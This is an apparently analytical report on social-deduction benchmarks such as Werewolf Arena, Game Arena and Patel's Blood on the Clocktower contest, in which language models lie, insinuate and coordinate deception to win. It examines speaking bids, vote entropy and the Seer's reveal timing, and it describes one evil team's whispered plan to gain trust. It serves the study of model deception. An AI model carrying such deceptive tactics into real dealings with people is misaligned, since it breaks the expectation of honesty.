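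Grok's players eliminated Haiku in 23 of the 50 games when it was the Parsnip, but in only 5 of the 50 when it was honest. They never eliminated another Grok player in the honest games. If they had chosen at random among the five players, the probability of all five eliminations falling on Haiku would have been 1 in 3,125. So the Grok players were biased against the outsider, either because of its style or because, as a weaker model, it made clumsier arguments. But Haiku's behaviour as the Parsnip led them to eliminate it more than four times as often, which the bias alone does not explain.

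Grok's failure to catch Claude Sonnet 4.5, another outsider, also suggests that being different was not enough to get a player eliminated. These findings come from one detecting model in a very simple game, so they do not establish how much Gemini relied on style in the 2024 final. But they show that a control with an honest outsider, which the Werewolf Arena tournament lacked, can separate the two effects.

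Another solution would be to assign models to players without regard to their roles, so that Gemini and GPT-4 appeared on both teams. A player's style would then reveal nothing about which team it was on. But researchers could no longer credit a team's win to one model, and they would have to compare individual votes and statements over many more games. Alternatively, a separate model could rewrite every statement in a uniform style before the other players read it. That would keep single-model teams, but it might also remove hesitations, evasions and other signs that a player good at detecting deception should notice.

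## Who spoke, and when votes settled

Werewolf Arena records every bid to speak. Bailis and colleagues also had each player cast a hypothetical vote after every statement, to track how opinion changed during a debate. They used these records to study who gets to speak and how quickly a group settles on a suspect.

### Bids over the course of a debate

At the start of the debate, when players have little information, most bid 0, which means they only want to listen. More of them want to speak as the debate continues. Players mentioned in the previous turn are much keener to speak. About 40% of their bids are 4, the top of the scale, and this share stays roughly constant throughout. Some of their other bids may be lower because a mention can be a passing remark, which doesn't call for a 4.

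Because of these bids, the last speaker's choice of names strongly influences who speaks next once a debate is under way. If a statement names two players, each with an independent 40% chance of bidding 4, at least one of them will do so 64% of the time. With three players, the figure is 78%.

The opening turn is much easier to win. If four of the seven players on the first day bid 0, only three are competing for it, and a bid of 1 or 2 may be enough.

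### Eight turns shared by two teams

In the final, GPT-4's Werewolves tended to bid higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and they spoke more often. Bailis and colleagues report each team's average number of turns per round.

| Teams | Werewolves' turns | Village team's turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Werewolves, Gemini village | 3.13 | 4.86 | 7.99 |
| Gemini Werewolves, GPT-4 village | 1.75 | 6.25 | 8.00 |

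Werewolf Arena concludes that GPT-4 spoke more often than Gemini in both roles, but the results for the two roles are a single finding. Each debate has eight turns, and the village team gets the turns the Werewolves don't take. GPT-4's Werewolves took 1.38 more turns than Gemini's, so Gemini's village team necessarily had about 1.38 fewer than GPT-4's.

The gap between the village teams could have arisen even if the two models had behaved identically as villagers, and Bailis and colleagues did notice that the models' bids were more alike in that role. Or Gemini's villagers may have been quiet and left GPT-4's Werewolves turns that a more talkative village would have taken. Turn counts from the final cannot distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that its win counts cannot distinguish good detection from poor deception. The bids are more useful because they record how strongly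 each side bid even when it did not get the turn, and they suggest that most of the difference came from the Werewolves.

Whether 3.13 turns is a lot depends on how many players and Werewolves are left. The first debate usually has seven players, two of them Werewolves, so the Werewolves' proportional share would be 8 × 2/7 = 2.29 turns. By that standard, GPT-4's Werewolves took 37% more turns than their share and Gemini's took 23% fewer. With five players left, the share is 3.20 turns if two are Werewolves, slightly more than GPT-4's Werewolves averaged, and 1.60 if only one is, slightly less than Gemini's average.

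Differences in how long the Werewolves survived probably don't explain the gap. The averages cover every round, so a pair that survived longer would have had a larger proportional share without being any keener to talk. But Gemini won the final, so if the two models played each side equally often, GPT-4's Werewolves lost more games than Gemini's. A losing team usually spends at least one debate with a single Werewolf left, which lowers its proportional share. GPT-4's Werewolves therefore probably spoke more despite having the smaller proportional share. Comparing the turns in each debate with the proportional share for that debate would settle the question.

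### Did talking give the Werewolves away?

GPT-4's Werewolves spoke 79% more often than Gemini's. Bailis and colleagues suggest that the extra turns helped Gemini's villagers recognise GPT-4's Werewolves by their style, which is plausible. The extra turns also gave the Werewolves more chances to contradict themselves, and *Time to Talk* (2025), a study of Mafia games between people and a language-model agent, found that talking too much correlated with elimination.

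But suspicion may instead have led Werewolves to speak more. Other players mention a suspected Werewolf more often, and players who have just been mentioned often bid 4 and have an advantage in ties. Suspicion would therefore give a Werewolf more turns even if nothing it said increased that suspicion. An average over whole rounds cannot show which came first, so researchers would have to check whether votes against a Werewolf rose before or after it spoke.

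No experiment in the tournament varied how much the Werewolves talked. Limiting GPT-4's Werewolves to two turns per debate in half of the games, for example, would have done so, but it would also have changed what they said, since a player with only two turns would presumably save them for its most important points. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own Werewolf agents, which choose when to speak by generating several thoughts and rating them. That process improves the content along with the timing, so their comparison with a simpler system doesn't isolate the effect of either. They suggest controlling the content of the dialogue and changing only when the players speak.

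In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the wording of statements, though not on their number. They replayed days from 30 seven-player Werewolf games after rewriting one speaker's statements to make the language simpler or richer, or the tone blunter or friendlier, while trying to keep the content the same. The changes had no effect on how much the other agents trusted the speaker.

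This is some evidence against the idea that villagers penalise style alone. However, all the players ran on the same DeepSeek model, and Li and colleagues left out indirect hints, the style closest to GPT-4's insinuations. When they rewrote statements as hints, their two human checkers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases. So the result doesn't show whether insinuation makes a Werewolf look guilty.

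### Derek and Ginger

Bailis and colleagues tracked opinion during each debate by collecting what they call synthetic votes. After each statement, every player voted based on the debate so far. These votes did not count in the game, and the framework did not add them to the players' memories, so they did not influence the rest of the debate.

In one debate, Ginger, the Seer, announces that Derek is a Werewolf. (In the earlier example, Ginger was a Werewolf.) The synthetic votes split at once, with some villagers believing Ginger and others suspecting Ginger of lying. Derek responds by inventing a role and accusing someone else, which turns an unconvinced Villager against Derek. The Doctor still suspects Ginger, and switches to Derek only after another player, Tyler, supports Ginger and criticises Derek's behaviour.

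The final vote alone would not show most of this. The Seer's accusation was true but did not persuade everyone, and Derek's defence seems to have lost him more support than it gained. A second speaker seems to have mattered, because the Doctor had already heard Ginger's accusation and Derek's reply without changing sides. But this is a single debate, and a vote that changes after a statement may have changed for another reason.

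### Measuring agreement

To combine many debates, Bailis and colleagues calculated voting entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the fraction of votes that one player receives, and the sum runs over all players who receive any. The result, in bits, is zero if every vote goes to the same player and rises as the votes spread out.

If seven votes split 4–2–1, the fractions 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 contribute 0.46, 0.52 and 0.40 bits, for a total entropy of 1.38 bits. If all seven players vote for different people, the entropy is 2.81 bits.

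| Split of seven votes | Entropy in bits | Enough for exile? |
|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 4–2–1 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 3–3–1 | 1.45 | No |
| 4–1–1–1 | 1.66 | Yes |
| 1–1–1–1–1–1–1 | 2.81 | No |

Entropy can fall without bringing an exile closer. A 3–3–1 split has less entropy than a 4–1–1–1 split, but only the second has a majority. Bailis and colleagues therefore separately recorded when enough players agreed on whom to exile.

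The researchers averaged vote entropy after each statement across all games that reached a given round. Entropy fell during the debates, most sharply in the early rounds, which they attribute to greater uncertainty at the start of a game. The shrinking number of voters also explains part of this pattern. The maximum possible entropy is 2.81 bits with seven voters, 2.32 with five and 1.58 with three, so entropy has less room to fall in later debates.

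On average, a majority formed between the second and fifth statements. Random voting could produce a similar result, because a debate with eight polls offers eight chances for a majority to appear. If seven players each voted at random for one of the other six in every poll, a majority would appear in only 6% of polls, but about 40% of debates would have at least one. In those debates, the first majority would come after 4.2 statements on average. With five players voting at random, 90% of debates would have a majority, and the first would come after an average of 3.1 statements.

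Both averages fall within the reported range. Bailis and colleagues do not say whether a majority had to last, or how they treated debates in which none formed, so much of the timing could be due to chance. The falling entropy is better evidence that the players were coming to agree, because entropy would have stayed level if they had voted at random.

### The value of an early turn

If a majority usually forms by the fourth or fifth statement, the first few speakers address undecided voters, while later speakers have to change minds. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of debates between language models, points out that changing the speaking order also changes what later speakers respond to. In Werewolf, an early accusation can determine what everyone else talks about.

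Naming a target may be enough to start a majority. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games for testing the social skills of language models, includes two elimination games, Survivor and Dead Last. When a player called on the others to vote someone out, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% by chance. At that rate, one call in a seven-player debate would attract between three and four votes, about enough for exile once the caller's own vote is added. The true effect is probably smaller, since players may tend to call for votes against someone who is already unpopular.

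Speaking first can also draw votes. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, studied thousands of Mafia games with 8 to 100 players, nearly all running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. In some games the players spoke one at a time from a random starting point, and in others they all wrote their statements at once. When they took turns, 49% of later statements named the first speaker, compared with 18% for the player listed first when everyone wrote at once. The group also voted out the first speaker 1.66 times as often as expected if position made no difference, and that speaker was usually innocent.

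The low opening bids in Werewolf Arena could therefore reflect caution as well as having nothing to say. The players pass up turns that are easy to win and may be influential. A Werewolf willing to take the risk could use the opening turn to cast suspicion on someone before the village has a suspect.

Late turns remain valuable to the accused, because exile requires more than half of the votes. With the votes at 4–2–1, the leading suspect escapes if one of the four voters changes sides, while exiling the runner-up instead takes two more votes. Blocking an exile late in a debate is therefore easier than redirecting it, which helps a Werewolf who is in trouble.

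Quick agreement can also be wrong. Huang and Xiao counted days on which at least 75% of the votes went to one player. These landslides were about equally common whether players took turns or wrote simultaneously. But after turn-taking, they went against a mafia member only 1.08 times as often as chance, compared with 2.53 times after simultaneous statements. When players hear one another before committing themselves, as they do in Werewolf Arena, many of them may be repeating a single guess.

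Bailis and colleagues suggest that a future version could end a debate once the players reach a consensus, which would avoid repetition in the later rounds. Ending debates early would also make the first turns even more important and could deny the accused a chance to reply. If the rule acted on the first majority in the synthetic votes, a brief and accidental agreement could decide an exile.

### Does bidding deserve the credit?

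Bailis and colleagues take the early majorities as a sign that bidding brings out important information early. This is plausible, because a Seer with something to report could speak first by bidding 2 or 3 while most of the others bid 0. If seven players spoke in random order, the Seer would speak fourth on average.

By the first debate, the Seer has investigated only one of the seven other players, two of whom are Werewolves, so the chance of having found one is 2/7. The Seer may also have been killed during the night. In most first debates, then, the Seer cannot name a Werewolf, and an early majority must form for another reason, perhaps because players join the first plausible accusation.

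Language models can also agree quickly without bidding. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models gave their verdicts one after another in a fixed order, which substantially raised the rate of agreement. For one pair of models, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when one model went first, but only 40% did when the other went first. Moral debates have no hidden liars, so these figures may not carry over to Werewolf. They do show that early consensus alone is not evidence that bidding had an effect.

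To test whether bidding helps groups agree sooner or choose better, researchers would need to compare it with a fixed or random speaking order while keeping the models and other rules the same. Bailis and colleagues did not run that comparison. *WOLF* adopted bidding on the grounds that it prevents rigid orderings and better captures spontaneous discussion, but those reasons don't establish either effect. Huang and Xiao compared turn-taking with simultaneous statements and with silence, but not with bidding.

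The largest test of Werewolf rules does not fill the gap either. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same eight roles and ran 500 games under each of four sets of rules, none of which included bidding. The speaking order was fixed in one set, rotated daily in another and started with a random player in the other two. Whenever they changed the order, they also changed other rules, such as the order of voting or what happened after a tie.

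The missing experiment would need only about 63 first-day debates under each speaking rule. That would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one statement in when a majority forms, assuming that point varies between debates with a standard deviation of two statements. Researchers should also record how often the majority picked a Werewolf, because a speaking rule might speed up agreement merely by encouraging players to copy one another.

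### What repeated polling measures

Polling people after every statement would probably change the debate, since someone who has voted against Derek three times may feel committed to that view. Synthetic votes avoid this because the players do not remember them. The votes measure how an agent would vote if the debate stopped at that moment, which is not quite the same as what the agent believes.

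The Werewolves already know who the Werewolves are, so their votes reflect strategy. They cast two of the seven votes in a typical first debate and need only two members of the village team to form a majority of four. Separate entropy figures for the village team would better show whom the uninformed players suspect.

Votes also don't show how confident players are. A villager with a slight preference for Derek counts as much as one who is certain, and early in the first debate many votes must be little more than guesses. Allowing players to name nobody might produce very different results. Fauchard and colleagues also polled players in the middle and at the end of each debate, without affecting the game. They asked whether anyone was secretly pursuing a goal that did not fit that player's role, and accepted "None" as an answer. Players answered "None" more than 90% of the time, even though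 many of the games included such a player. The question was harder than choosing whom to exile, but the result suggests that agents don't necessarily suspect anyone in particular when they have to name someone.

Some changes between polls will also be random. As a control for their rewriting experiment, Li and colleagues replayed days without rewriting anything, and 14–16% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. If each of seven votes independently had a 15% chance of changing, at least one would change between two polls 68% of the time, even if nobody spoke. The Doctor's switch from Ginger to Derek changed only one vote, so it could have been random.

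The true rate in Werewolf Arena could be higher or lower, because its players ran on different models and the replays by Li and colleagues regenerated part of the discussion as well as the votes. Researchers could measure it by comparing the synthetic vote after the eighth statement with the real vote that follows, since the players hear nothing new in between. They could also ask each player to vote ten times after every statement. If the Doctor named Ginger nine times out of ten before Tyler spoke and twice out of ten afterwards, the change would probably not be due to chance.

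## What happened when the Seer spoke out

In the debate about Derek, the Seer told the truth, but several players did not believe it. A Seer runs that risk with every reveal, a public statement of its own role or another player's. Bailis and colleagues call the choice between speaking and staying silent the Seer's dilemma, and they compared how the six models handled it.

### The dilemma

By speaking out, the Seer can get a Werewolf exiled the same day, but the Werewolves then know whom to attack that night. Staying silent is safer and lets the Seer learn another player's role each night, but the Seer may be killed before sharing anything.

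The night attack does help the villagers in one way. Werewolves never remove one of their own, so a self-declared Seer who dies at night was not a Werewolf, and the survivors have good reason to trust what that player said. Braverman and colleagues used a similar idea in a strategy for large games. Their detective investigates quietly for a while, sends an encrypted list of cleared citizens to everyone on it, and then asks the group to eliminate the detective. The elimination proves that the list is genuine, and the cleared citizens can then coordinate in secret, much as the mafia does. In their analysis, knowing who is innocent matters more than knowing who is guilty, because the detective is unlikely to live long enough to find more than about half of the mafia. A village of six is hardly large enough to sacrifice its Seer this way.

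The attack is a danger only because everyone can see who made the reveal. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) proved which strategy is best in a game with one Mafia member and one Detective. That strategy keeps the Detective anonymous for nearly the whole game. On the first day, the players submit messages through a cryptographic procedure that publishes them without showing who sent which. The Detective's message contains a hidden random ordering of the other players, which the group unlocks one name at a time. The village eliminates players from the front of the list while the Detective investigates from the back, so no vote falls on the Detective or on anyone the Detective has cleared. The Detective speaks openly only after finding the Mafia member, using a digital signature that matches the original message.

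A Mafia member who submits a false Detective message is certain to lose if the game has at least five players. Everyone except the two players claiming to be the Detective must be innocent, so the village can eliminate one claimant and then the other. Brand notes that this strategy does not work against a larger Mafia, because one member can pose as the Detective while another hides among the villagers.

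Werewolf Arena has two Werewolves. Suppose the Seer reveals their role on the first day, one Werewolf also claims to be the Seer, and the village mistakenly exiles the real Seer that day and the Werewolf the next. If the attack after each exile succeeds, two village players are left with the second Werewolf, and one more mistaken exile loses the village the game.

### Five measures of the Seer's play

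Bailis and colleagues report five measures for each model:

- Reveals per game is the average number of reveals the Seer made.
- First reveal is the average round in which the Seer first disclosed its identity. The count must start at 0, since GPT-3.5's average is 0.00.
- Unmasked is the percentage of reveals that correctly identified a Werewolf.
- Believed is the percentage of those Werewolf reveals that led to the Werewolf's exile.
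- Backfired is the percentage of Werewolf reveals after which the village exiled the Seer instead.

| Model | Reveals per game | First reveal | Unmasked | Believed | Backfired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.67 | 61.1% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 1.25 | 0.11 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.33 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
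| GPT-4o | 1.43 | 1.33 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

A Seer who announces that someone is innocent helps the village but lowers the Unmasked score, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor play. A Seer who always reported the first night's result would name a Werewolf 2/7 of the time, or 28.6%. Gemini Pro, whose Seers nearly always spoke on the first day, scored close to that.

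Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the contestants, identified the reveals in the game logs, and Bailis and colleagues don't report that a person checked its work. If it missed some of GPT-4's more indirect hints, for example, GPT-4's Seers would seem to have waited longer than they did.

### Recovering the counts

The percentages hide how few reveals there were. The table below is a reconstruction, using the smallest whole numbers that fit the published figures.

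| Model | Games | Reveals | Werewolf reveals | Believed | Backfired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The tournament's schedule helps check these numbers. Each model played 15 games as the village team, or 20 for the two finalists if the final divided the sides equally. Doubling the counts for any model except GPT-4 would require more games than that model played. GPT-4's figures fit either 4 reveals in 5 games or 16 reveals in 20 games, with 12 Werewolf reveals and 8 believed in the latter case.

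For the other five models, the reconstruction includes 67 of the 80 scheduled games. Bailis and colleagues may have left out games in which the Seer died on the first night, before having a chance to speak. If the Werewolves and the Doctor choose at random, that happens in about 15% of games, which would leave about 68.

With so few reveals, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. GPT-4o's village believed 10 of 11 Werewolf reveals and Gemini 1.5 Pro's believed 6 of 11, but Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.15 for that gap. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is more convincing, with a *p*-value of 0.01, although it is one of the largest of the fifteen pairwise comparisons. Both tests also treat the reveals as independent, but some came from the same game. The researchers counted each revealed player once per round, so a Seer who repeated an accusation the next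 day added another reveal.

The paper's text states that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest Believed percentages, but its table lists 75.0% for Gemini Pro and 66.7% for GPT-4. Both figures may be based on only three or four reveals, so neither ranking is very reliable.

The figures in the Backfired column also do not match the column's definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 11 Werewolf reveals, so one backfire would be 9.1%, but the published figure is 5.6%, which is one out of all 18 reveals. Gemini 1.5 Flash made only one Werewolf reveal, so its figure should be either 0% or 100%, but the table lists 14.3%, or one in seven.

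The choice of denominator changes the ranking. According to the text, reveals backfired on Flash and "to a lesser extent" on GPT-3.5, but in the table GPT-3.5 has a much higher rate than Flash, at 23.1%. If every backfire followed a Werewolf reveal, the rate as defined would be one out of one for Flash and three out of five for GPT-3.5, which matches the order in the text.

### Does waiting pay?

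GPT-4's Seers first revealed themselves in round 2.00 on average, the third debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged 0.67. Bailis and colleagues attribute the delay to self-preservation and information gathering. They suggest that GPT-4's "strategically timed reveals" were more likely to convince the village.

A Seer can reveal something in the third debate only if it is still alive, and by then it has investigated three players, compared with one by the first debate. To see how much this matters, suppose that the Seer stays silent and each night investigates a random living player it has not yet investigated. Suppose also that the Werewolves attack village players at random, the Doctor always guesses wrong and the village exiles nobody.

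| Debate | Chance that the Seer is alive | Chance that a living Seer has found a Werewolf | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 29% | 24% |
| Second | 67% | 56% | 37% |
| Third | 50% | 81% | 40% |

The Seers who reach the third debate are therefore well informed, but half of all Seers die before then. Those deaths do not lower the Believed percentage, because these Seers made no reveals. A model that always waited to reveal could score very well on that measure and still lose most of its Seers' information.

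A Seer who finds a Werewolf on the first night loses more by waiting. Under the same assumptions, a Seer alive in the first debate has a 60% chance of reaching the third. If the village believes 55% of first-day reveals, it would have to believe about 92% of third-day reveals to exile that Werewolf equally often. This comparison leaves out the risk that a Seer who reveals early will die the next night and make no further discoveries.

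Silence may not protect the Seer. Fauchard and colleagues studied players who prioritized survival, and keeping quiet about their roles did not clearly help them. In *WOLF*, Seers drew slightly more suspicion than Werewolves, averaging 55.1% against 53.3%. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before a reveal and 48.5% afterwards. This suggests that speaking out can make a Seer look more trustworthy, but the data include only 61 statements by Seers, and some Seers may have waited to speak until the other players already trusted them.

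The best time to speak also depends on how long the game lasts. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (2024) describes a five-player version in which the first day tends to decide the game. The Seer begins that day with one result, and the recommended tactic is to announce it immediately because there may be no second day.

The Werewolf Arena figures do not separate the effect of the Seer's timing from the effect of the model playing the role. GPT-4 and GPT-4o Seers waited longest, and their villages believed them most of the time when they revealed a Werewolf, but both models were also much more capable than GPT-3.5, whose Seers always spoke in the first round. Gemini Pro's Seers spoke almost as early as GPT-3.5's and did far better. Comparing early and late reveals by the same model would be more informative, but the tournament had too few of either for that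 comparison.

### Winning a turn in time

Bidding complicates the dilemma because a Seer who decides to speak still has to win a turn, preferably before the other players settle on a suspect. The opening turn is the easiest to win. A Seer who listens first may face several high bids by the time it wants to speak.

A reveal late in the debate gives the accused less chance to reply, but it also gives other players less time to back the Seer, as Tyler did against Derek.

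A Seer who did not reveal their role may have chosen to stay silent or may have lost the bidding, and the five measures do not distinguish the two. GPT-4's villagers took 6.25 turns per round in the final, more than one each even with five of them alive, so a lack of turns is unlikely to explain all of its Seers' delay. The bids could distinguish a Seer who bid 0 and meant to wait from one who bid 3 and lost, but Bailis and colleagues do not report the Seers' bids separately.

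### Believing a witness and catching a liar

Whether a reveal counts as believed depends on how the village votes. In a first debate with seven players, the Seer needs three of the four other village players to agree, assuming both Werewolves vote for someone else. If only two are convinced, the Werewolf stays and the reveal counts as disbelieved. In a third debate with two Werewolves and three village players left, both of the other village players have to agree with the Seer.

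Individual beliefs would be more informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models transcripts of Werewolf games from an innocent player's point of view. They asked each model 16 questions about whether a particular player was the Werewolf, including how probable it was and how to vote. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well, and their stated probabilities measured it fairly well. Asking villagers for a probability before and after the Seer's reveal could therefore show how much it changed each villager's mind, at least with capable models.

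Bailis and colleagues take the cases where speaking out backfired as a sign that some Seers failed to persuade. But the same model played the Seer and the other villagers, so GPT-3.5's poor result may come from unconvincing Seers, from villagers who judged good evidence badly, or from both. Putting a GPT-4o Seer in a village of GPT-3.5 players, and a GPT-3.5 Seer in a village of GPT-4o players, would help separate these explanations.

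Persuasion may depend less on wording than the term implies, since Li and colleagues found that rephrasing a player's statements did not change how much the others trusted that player. However, their test of politeness left out role claims and reports of investigations, the statements that matter most in a reveal.

A village can also believe a true Seer without being good at detecting lies. The Seer has already used a special power to identify the Werewolf, and the others only have to decide whether to accept the testimony. A village that trusted everyone who claimed to be the Seer would have an excellent Believed score, but a Werewolf could easily fool it.

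The five measures do not include how often villagers believe false claims, which researchers also need to know to measure judgement. How much a villager should trust a claim depends on how often Werewolves make false ones. Under the assumptions used above, a true Seer can name a Werewolf in the first debate in about 24% of games. If Werewolves pretended to be a Seer who had found a Werewolf equally often, a villager who heard one such claim and had no other evidence should think it equally likely to be true or false.

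Unaided detection means spotting a Werewolf from what it says and does, without the Seer's help. *WOLF* comes closer to measuring this, because its players judged whether each statement was deceptive. Their judgements matched the speakers' own labels 57% of the time according to the counts in its results, although its summary gives 52%. The speakers labelled about 72% of the statements deceptive, so a player who distrusted every statement would have been right more often.

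## Larger tournaments with newer models

The 2024 tournament consisted of 100 games between six models that are now old. Later contests used stronger models, and most had more games. But each also changed the rules of discussion, so any difference in results may come from the models, the rules or both.

### How the players take turns

Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, based its 2025 benchmark on Werewolf Arena but dropped the bidding. Each day has three rounds of discussion, and in each round every player chooses to defend itself, attack someone, offer a neutral analysis or pass. Defenders speak first, then attackers, then analysts. An accused player can therefore reply early by choosing to defend itself, whereas in Werewolf Arena it needs a high bid and sometimes a lucky draw.

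Foaster's games have six players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary Villagers. The Witch has one potion that saves the Werewolves' victim and another that kills a player. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties in the daytime vote. The election gives them something to discuss on the first day, when they otherwise know almost nothing. They can ask why someone ran, or why two players voted for each other.

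*WOLF*, published in December 2025, kept Werewolf Arena's eight roles and its bidding, with a scale of 0 to 10 and the penalty for overbidding described earlier. Its logs include every bid, but its published results do not analyse them.

Google's Game Arena tournament, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reported in September 2026, also uses Werewolf Arena's eight roles. Each player gets up to two turns a day, and the starting player changes daily. Seven survivors can make 14 statements in the first debate, compared with eight statements in Werewolf Arena, and players can't get extra turns by asking.

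*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) used Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. An evil player called the Demon kills someone each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Every player has a role with its own power, and the information players receive can be false. Players talk in public but, unlike in Werewolf Arena's debates, can also whisper to one another, so evil teammates can revise their plan during the day.

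| Contest | Speaking rule | Models on a team | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf Arena (2024) | Bids from 0 to 4, eight turns per debate | One | 100 |
| Foaster (2025) | Three times around: defence, attack, analysis | One | 210 |
| *WOLF* (2025) | Bids from 0 to 10, penalty for overbidding | Not named | 100 |
| Game Arena (2026) | Twice around, rotating order | Mixed | 31,472 |
| Patel (2026) | Public talk and private whispers | One | 386 |

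### Which models won

Foaster began with seven models. Each of the 21 pairs played ten games, five with each model as the Werewolves. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first by a wide margin. Foaster rates the models with Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Each model has separate ratings for playing as the Werewolves and as the village.

| Model | Rating as the Werewolves | Rating as the village |
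|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Kimi K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 | 1239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 |
| Qwen3 | 1077 | 1274 |
| GPT-OSS | 931 | 1030 |

These ratings imply that GPT-5's Werewolves would win about 88% of their games against a village that beat Kimi K2's Werewolves half of the time. Five games with each side are too few to establish much about a single pairing. GPT-5's overall lead is more secure because it played 30 games in each role, but the order in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance.

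Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues collected far more data, running 31,472 games with eight of the models available in February 2026. They also mixed the teams, so the two Werewolves in a game could run on different models. A player's writing style may have revealed its team in the 2024 final, but mixing the teams prevented this.

A win by a mixed team is weak evidence about any one member, so the researchers calculated how often each model's side won when that model held a particular role. Over thousands of games, every model gets a similar mix of strong and weak teammates. If the eight models played the Seer equally often, each did so about 3,900 times, enough to measure its win rate in that role to within about 1.6 percentage points.

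The researchers still had to combine the roles into one rating. The Villager role would dominate a plain average, because half of the players hold it. They instead set up an imaginary contest in which one chooser picks model A, another picks model B and a third picks a role. If *v*(A, *r*) is the win rate of model A's side when A plays role *r*, the payoffs are:

- for the chooser of A, *v*(A, *r*) − *v*(B, *r*)
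- for the chooser of B, *v*(B, *r*) − *v*(A, *r*)
- for the chooser of the role, the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead

If A's side wins 58% of its games when A is the Seer, and B's side wins 52% when B is the Seer, then choosing that role gains A's chooser 6 points, loses B's chooser 6 and gains the role's chooser 6. The role's chooser therefore favours roles in which the models differ most. The researchers then calculate an equilibrium, which assigns probabilities to the possible choices so that no chooser would gain by changing its own. There may be many equilibria, so they use the one that spreads the probabilities most widely, which keeps the rating from depending on a single role. They also give less weight to differences that could be noise. A model's rating is its average lead across opponents and roles, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities.

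| Model | Company | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
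| Grok 4 | xAI | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

The leader's rating is close to zero because both choosers tend to pick the strongest model, which then competes with itself. The data do not clearly separate GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5, or the two Grok models from each other. Google ran the tournament and its models took the top two places, but it published the complete game logs, so outsiders can check the result.

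Ratings by role separate skill as a Werewolf from skill on the village team. Both Gemini models helped their side in all four roles, while GPT-5 mini hurt its side in all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

The researchers also calculated how replacing one model with another in the same role would affect a team. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. They tried to find out which pairs of models work best together, but the results were inconclusive, partly because 48% of the possible comparisons between pairs had no data even after 31,472 games.

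The size of the tournament made its ranking more consistent. In a small sample, model A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, which leaves no clear order. The full set of games had no such cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games had about two on average. The tournaments of 2024 and 2025 were much smaller than that.

In each of Patel's 386 games, copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which implies that it would win about 92% of games between them.

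Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March, according to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), an article about the project on a web-hosting company's blog. That gap implies a 97% win rate. Such fast improvement in a related game suggests that Game Arena's ranking of models from February is a poor guide to the strongest models now.

### Plans that use true information

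Patel describes a game in which GPT-6 Astra's evil team used an honest player's power to its advantage. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives hints about who is evil. An evil teammate whose power would keep working after death suggested in a whisper that the Demon accuse this teammate. The Demon did, and the good players executed the teammate. The Undertaker, a good player, then used its power to learn the dead player's role and announced that the accusation had been correct. The good team came to trust the Demon more than anyone else, and evil won.

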